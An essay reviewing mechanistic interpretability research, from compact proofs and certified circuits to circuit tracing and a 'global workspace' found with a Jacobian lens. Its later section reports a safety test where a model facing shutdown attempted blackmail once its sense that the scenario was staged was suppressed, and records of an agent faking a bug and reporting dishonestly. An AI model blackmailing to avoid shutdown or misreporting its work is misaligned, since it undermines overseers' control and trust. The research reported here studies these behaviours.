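If someone understands how a network works, the explanation can shorten a proof about it. A network with one neuron can find the larger of two numbers by computing

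a + max(0, b − a).

If a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 999, checking every pair takes a million calculations. A proof that uses the mechanism needs only two cases. If b is larger, the neuron outputs b − a and the total is b. Otherwise, the neuron outputs 0 and the total is a.

Training rarely produces such tidy weights. Suppose the network multiplies the neuron's output by 1.01 instead of 1. The answer is then too large by 0.01 × (b − a) when b is larger, and correct otherwise. Since b − a is at most 999, the error is always less than 10. The proof is still a few lines long, but it now bounds the error instead of establishing perfect accuracy.

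Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks trained to pick the largest of several numbers, and compared the proofs by length and by how close the bounds came to the true accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the networks worked, and a more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds.

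A major difficulty was that small errors without any apparent structure accumulated. Suppose an explanation of a network leaves out 100 contributions to the output, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the contributions will typically add up to about +1 or −1. A proof that doesn't establish the signs has to allow for a total as large as 10 in either direction. In a network with many layers, this allowance can grow until the bound is useless, even if the explanation is nearly right.

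### Certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues obtained proofs for somewhat larger image classifiers. They used a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's outputs stay within certain limits for every input in a continuous region. To compare a circuit with the full network, they placed a copy of the circuit beside the network, gave both the same input, and used the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. Starting from the whole network, they removed one component at a time and kept each removal only if the verifier could still certify the bound.

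For comparison, they also ran the same procedure with a check on sampled inputs instead of a proof. The table gives averages over 100 runs for each set of images. Circuit size is counted in neurons for the digits and in filters, which are larger components, for the other images. "Held" is the percentage of circuits that stayed within the allowed difference throughout the region.

| Images | Sampled: size | Sampled: held | Certified: size | Certified: held | Certified: time |
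|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 min |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 min |

The sampled method took less than half a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits needed only about one to three more components.

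These proofs also show that a problem can be hard in general but easy in a particular case. Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets, which are sets of components such that every working circuit includes at least one component from each set. If one blocking set contains components 1 and 2, and another contains only component 3, every working circuit must include component 3 and at least one of components 1 and 2. A working circuit with two components is therefore one of the smallest possible. In some of their runs, the removal procedure found a circuit of the minimum size that the blocking sets allowed. This reasoning requires that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, which they ensured by using a stricter test of whether a circuit works.

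The certificates cover only small regions around chosen images, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle the most advanced models. A certificate also establishes which components suffice without explaining what they do. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a further weakness, which is that a discovery method may find a different circuit when given different examples of the same concept. Proving that a fixed circuit is faithful does not solve this, so the paper instead offers guarantees about the stability of the discovered circuit.

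### Structure that makes checking easy

Designers can also choose models that are easier to verify. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies when one can remove an input without changing any of a system's decisions. Two cases that differ only in that input but require different decisions show that the input is necessary. Showing that it is unnecessary means ruling out every such pair, and Simas proves that this is coNP-complete when the system is an arbitrary logic circuit.

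Finding out which parts of the input a classifier needs was much easier for a classifier of handwritten digits that Simas examined, which was a decision tree rather than a neural network. It divides each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four values, and asks a series of questions about the blocks. Every path through the questions ends in a leaf with a single prediction, and each leaf covers a simple range of values for each block. To test whether a block is necessary, one can compare pairs of leaves that give different predictions. If the ranges of two such leaves overlap on all the other blocks, two images can agree everywhere else and still get different predictions, so the block is necessary. If no pair overlaps in this way, the block can be removed without changing any prediction.

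On 510 distinct test images, 11 of the 16 blocks were enough to recover every prediction, but 15 were needed to do so for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. The tests alone would have made four necessary blocks look unnecessary. Comparing the leaves showed which blocks were needed across all possible images without running the classifier on each one.

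## How far neural networks have been explained by their parts

The leaves of a decision tree are good parts for explaining the tree because each one stands for a simple, readable condition. Researchers can also inspect the individual neurons of a language model, but most of them don't stand for anything that simple. Interpretability researchers have therefore had to look for other parts. Their results are an unusually good test of decomposition because networks are much easier to experiment on than brains.

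### Why single neurons are poor parts

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token of the text, and each layer adds to this vector. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons then processes each token's vector separately.

Researchers hoped that each neuron would respond to one thing, as some neurons in image classifiers appear to do. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity over many of them. Two neurons are enough to show the idea:

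| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | 0 | 1 |
| Violins | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is active for both cats and violins, so neither label fits it. The two neurons together still identify the concept as long as texts rarely mention both cats and taxes, since such texts produce the same pattern as violins. Removing neuron 1 would damage the network's handling of violins, but calling it the violin neuron would be as wrong as calling a transistor the Donkey Kong transistor.

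### Features instead of neurons

Sparse dictionary methods try to recover such patterns. A researcher trains a second, simpler network to rebuild the first one's activity from a large stock of patterns, called features, using as few as possible at a time. If y is the vector to rebuild, dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, and aᵢ is how active that feature is, training reduces

‖y − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × (a penalty on active features),

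where a larger λ leads to fewer active features. In the example, the method could rebuild the vector (1, 1) as violins or as cats plus taxes. Both are exact, but the penalty favours violins because that takes one feature instead of two. Nobody tells the method which concepts to look for. Researchers label the features afterwards, mainly by reading the texts on which each one is active.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the activation vector at one layer and helps imitate the output of the neuron blocks from that layer onwards. This makes it possible to follow how one feature affects another. They trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the AI company where they worked.

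To trace a circuit for one prompt, researchers replace the neuron blocks with features and add a correction for what the features don't reproduce. They also hold fixed how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. The input to every feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections, so they can draw the whole calculation as a graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Removing the least influential features typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.

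### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of their circuits covers the prompt "36+59=", which the model correctly completes with 95. In outline, the calculation runs like this:

1. Features for the two numbers represent their last digits, 6 and 9, as well as the numbers themselves and their approximate sizes.
2. One feature becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Other features respond to combinations of approximate sizes.
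3. The feature for 6 and 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5, while the others activate features for sums near 92.
4. Together these activate a feature for sums that end in 95, and the model outputs 95.

Neither pathway is enough alone, but together they determine the sum. If the approximate pathway has narrowed it to between 88 and 97, for example, a last digit of 5 means the answer is 95, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

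The second step is there because of how features work. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold, which we can set to zero. Let p(1) and p(2) be the contributions of 1 and 2 as the first number, and q(3) and q(4) those of 3 and 4 as the second. A feature that detected a sum of 5 directly would need both p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) to be positive. Adding these and regrouping gives

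[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0.

At least one bracket must then be positive, so the feature would also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum isn't 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate stage with features for particular pairs, and Ameisen and colleagues found such a stage.

The graph describes the replacement features, so the researchers checked whether Claude itself works this way by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time in the original model. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the whole last-digit pathway but left the approximate one mostly intact. The output changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had found the last digit by adding 9 + 9. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The experiment is good evidence for two separate pathways, though the circuit does not predict exactly what happens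 when one of them fails.

Asking the model would not have revealed these pathways. The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that Claude, when asked how it had got the answer, described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Addition is also an unusually favourable case, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Before running this test, Ameisen and colleagues wrongly thought the feature for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5. For most of a language model's abilities, researchers have no complete list of cases to check a label against.

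### How much the features leave out

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their largest sets of features reproduced the neurons' output. Reconstruction error is 0% for a perfect copy.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

These errors build up from layer to layer. When features replaced all the neurons of the 18-layer model without any correction, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

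The output matches exactly only because the correction supplies whatever is missing. The correction appears in the graph as error nodes, whose activity is unexplained. When a request for malicious software was written with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see features connected with refusing but could not trace where they came from.

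Features can also reproduce the neurons' output without computing it in the same way. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to its replacement. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The circuits therefore describe nearby steps more reliably than long chains of cause and effect.

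Holding attention fixed leaves out another part of the explanation. One prompt asked when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option but did not show why that option was correct, because the model had selected it through attention. Researchers have since extended the method to cover attention.

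Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and added that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the rate for ordinary use could be higher or lower. The estimate still shows that a published circuit like the one for addition is not typical.

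*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence for decomposition. The researchers looked for the part of a model's network, at a given size, that best approximates the model's full output. In a variety of language models, a small part made up mostly of components from early layers could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities may therefore depend on far fewer components than the full output does, but how those components produce them still needs to be explained.

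### Different parts for the same network

The toy network of Hadad and colleagues had two working circuits with no components in common. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in small trained networks, where they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

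Dictionaries of features are not unique either. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries for the language model Llama 3 8B on the same data, changing only the random numbers used to start training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 were shared between runs.

The size of the dictionary matters too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which "during" comes next, and larger dictionaries had narrower features. A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one, leaving the general one to cover something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Ameisen and colleagues had to group similar features by hand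 to draw a readable circuit.

Researchers also compared cross-layer features with an older kind that imitates one neuron block at a time. On a prompt about capitals that ends with "Copenhagen", the older kind gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it hides an interaction visible in the older version, where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If that interaction also occurs in the original model, the simpler graph gives the wrong mechanism.

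Different decompositions of the same system are harmless if they predict the same result for every experiment. The four rooms, for example, can be described by their temperatures or by the differences between them, and both descriptions predict the same future. If two dictionaries imply different results when someone suppresses a feature, an experiment on the original model can show which is wrong. The cat and tax patterns add up to the same vector as the violin pattern, but removing the violin pattern from that vector would leave nothing, while removing the cat pattern would leave taxes. Researchers have run only a small fraction of the experiments that would distinguish the many candidate decompositions of large models.

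### The case for working from the top down

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should expect such difficulties because language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with a model's large-scale properties. They also doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, they suggest, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. A summary that omits rare cases would be of little use for safety, since those cases are often the dangerous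 ones.

They add evidence from the field's record:

- Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that mattered to a network's output. Some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared on a different set of texts.
- Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. These components explained less when the task's format changed slightly.
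- In March 2025, DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders, a type of sparse dictionary, a lower priority. They had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

Their alternative is representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across a whole layer. A researcher might record the layer's average activity when the model is following instructions to be honest, and again when it is following instructions to be dishonest. Suppose the layer has only two neurons and these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, −1). To score any activity, the researcher multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The honest average scores 5 and the dishonest one scores 0. New activity of (2, 1) scores 3, which is closer to the honest score. The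 same direction can also steer the model, since adding it to the dishonest average produces the honest one. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that researchers have used such methods to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to make them unlearn dangerous knowledge.

The evidence varies in quality. Saliency maps give no information about circuits, so their failure tells us little about whether circuits can be found. The Chinchilla and BERT results are more relevant, and they agree with the limits that Ameisen and colleagues found in their own method. DeepMind's result shows that a dictionary can be a poor tool for a task that needs only one measurement, but one might still help someone who doesn't yet know what to measure.

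Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They take this to mean that components matter less than how they are organised. Redundancy could equally explain the result, and it makes such removals hard to interpret in both models and brains.

The comparison with the weather favours one side less clearly than it seems to. Researchers who trace circuits also gave up on single neurons, and the features they study are patterns over many neurons. An honesty direction replaces thousands of numbers with a single score, so it can miss rare cases just as a small circuit can. The main difference is that representation engineers usually start with a concept they have chosen, while circuit researchers use a dictionary to find concepts and then try to work out how they interact. Averaging explains why weather forecasters can ignore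 individual molecules. Nobody has a comparable theory of which details of a language model can be ignored, so both groups have to find out by experiment.

### What would count as a good explanation

In 2024, Kästner and Crook argued that explaining a neural network one small aspect at a time doesn't reveal how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this broader understanding. But they concluded that researchers need to do more mechanistic work, as long as they coordinate it as biologists do. Biochemists had to work out how the reactions of fermentation connect. Similarly, researchers would have to work out how a network's circuit for addition connects to the circuits that recognise a sum in a word problem and write out the answer.

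In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi require an explanation to be about the model itself, to refer to things that really exist inside it, to give a chain of causes and effects, and to be falsifiable. The addition circuit gives such a chain, which a saliency map does not, and the experiment that gave 91 instead of 92 is an example of how a test can show the circuit to be an inadequate explanation. They also say that mechanistic interpretability rests on a conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand the explanations a network contains. Hendrycks and Hiscott agree that this is an assumption, but they raise it as an objection.

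In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi drew on several philosophical accounts of explanation to list the virtues of a good one, including accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify different cases. They thought compact proofs were promising because they favour explanations with several of these virtues at once. But they also noted that the field lacks a clear definition of simplicity, which makes it hard to judge whether a graph with 55 nodes is a simpler explanation than a paragraph about carrying digits.

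*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Lee Sharkey and other researchers in the field, divides reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what each part does and testing the description. It identifies unsolved problems at every stage. At the first stage, dictionaries leave too much error, depend on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and do not explain why related features lie close together. There is also no established theory of what a network's proper parts are. These problems support much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's description of the field, but not their advice to assume that the approach will fail, since unsolved problems with decomposition may only mean that researchers have been using the wrong parts.

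### A workspace of words

A result from July 2026 concerns parts of a different kind. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked in several of Anthropic's Claude models for patterns that make the model more likely to output a particular word, now or later. To find them, they calculated how a small change in the activation vector at one layer would change the vector at the final layer, and averaged this over a thousand texts. If J is the resulting table of average effects, h is the vector at the layer in question, and W is the table that turns a final vector into a score for each token, then

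W(Jh)

ranks the tokens that h tends to promote (apart from a rescaling step). They call the method the Jacobian lens and the collection of patterns the J-space.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens ranked "spider" highly, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the spider pattern for the ant pattern and left the rest of the vector unchanged, and the output changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that also needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

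To test whether these patterns matter more than others, the researchers split a vector representing a concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped one part at a time. In the naming task, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. The other task used 90 prompts like the one about the spider. The table shows how often the swap worked, which in the naming task meant that the new item was among the five most likely outputs.

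| What they exchanged | Naming an item | Answering in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| The lens patterns themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7% of the concept's variance in the naming task and about 10 to 15% in the other. The remainder's effect fell from 28% to 6% when Gurnee and colleagues prevented the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers. A small part of the activity therefore produced most of the effect, just as a thermostat wire carries little energy but controls the heater. Reconstruction error is also a doubtful measure of a dictionary, because the J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. A dictionary could reproduce 90% of the total variance and, in principle, miss the whole J-space.

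Only some of the model's processing involves the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its J-space pattern for Spanish with the one for French, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space patterns at each token across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly changed scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

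The researchers call the J-space a workspace after a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when it enters a shared system that many specialised processes can read. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. Following the theory, they tested whether one pattern can serve many purposes. Swapping the pattern for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same kind of swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the France example is one of the clearer cases.

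### What the lens made it possible to predict

Hendrycks and Hiscott had written that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent". The workspace result is at least a partial counterexample. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens ranked words such as "fake" and "fictional" highly while the model was processing the emails. When researchers removed the patterns for these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its behavior in the original test did not reveal this dependence on signs that the scenario was staged.

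Gurnee and colleagues also used the workspace idea to predict the effect of a new kind of training. If the same patterns guide both what a model could say and what it does, training it to write honest reflections when interrupted should also change its behaviour when it isn't interrupted. They trained Haiku 4.5 this way and tested it on 27 records of an agent that had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score when reporting on the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 patterns for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

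Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, though there has been some independent checking. Anthropic invited outside comments on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports replicating the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that some working memory of this kind exists, but not of all the more detailed claims about it. He expects the lens to suggest useful hypotheses, but also to produce many false alarms and miss important things.

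### Whether this supports reductionists or their critics

Critics of bottom-up explanation have good reason to welcome the result. Gurnee and colleagues identified the patterns by their average effect on the whole network's output, not by studying neurons one at a time. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in the same collection that the J-space has no neurons of its own. Its patterns are spread over the same units that carry everything else, so sorting the neurons into workspace neurons and others would not reveal it. The description in terms of words is also far shorter than one in terms of activations, and it can be used to make predictions.

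But the result gives no evidence that the whole has powers its parts lack. The table J is calculated from the network's weights and activations by ordinary calculus, and each pattern is a list of numbers for the same units. The exchange that changes the answer from 8 to 6 works because later layers apply their usual arithmetic to different numbers. A reductionist looking for useful groupings of the parts would hope to find this kind of higher-level structure.

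According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), these patterns have far more components reading from and writing to them than ordinary patterns do, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network. A small group of attention heads passes the patterns from one token to another. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that seemed to do this most, then inserted a concept's pattern while the model processed a question about whether it could detect an inserted thought. The model named the concept 9% of the time, down from 54%, whereas switching off the same number of random heads did not lower the rate. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

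The researchers began with the ability to put something into words and then looked for the components behind it, much as Krakauer and colleagues recommended for neuroscience. Top-down work found the relevant variables, and bottom-up work began to explain how the network moves them around. The result therefore counts against reductionism only if reductionism means that the smallest parts always give the best explanation.

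The explanation of the mechanism is still far from complete. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a pattern to enter the J-space, and they cannot predict which tasks will depend on it. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. It also lists words without showing how they are related. For example, it may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that eight is the number of the spider's legs, although the network must track such connections somehow.
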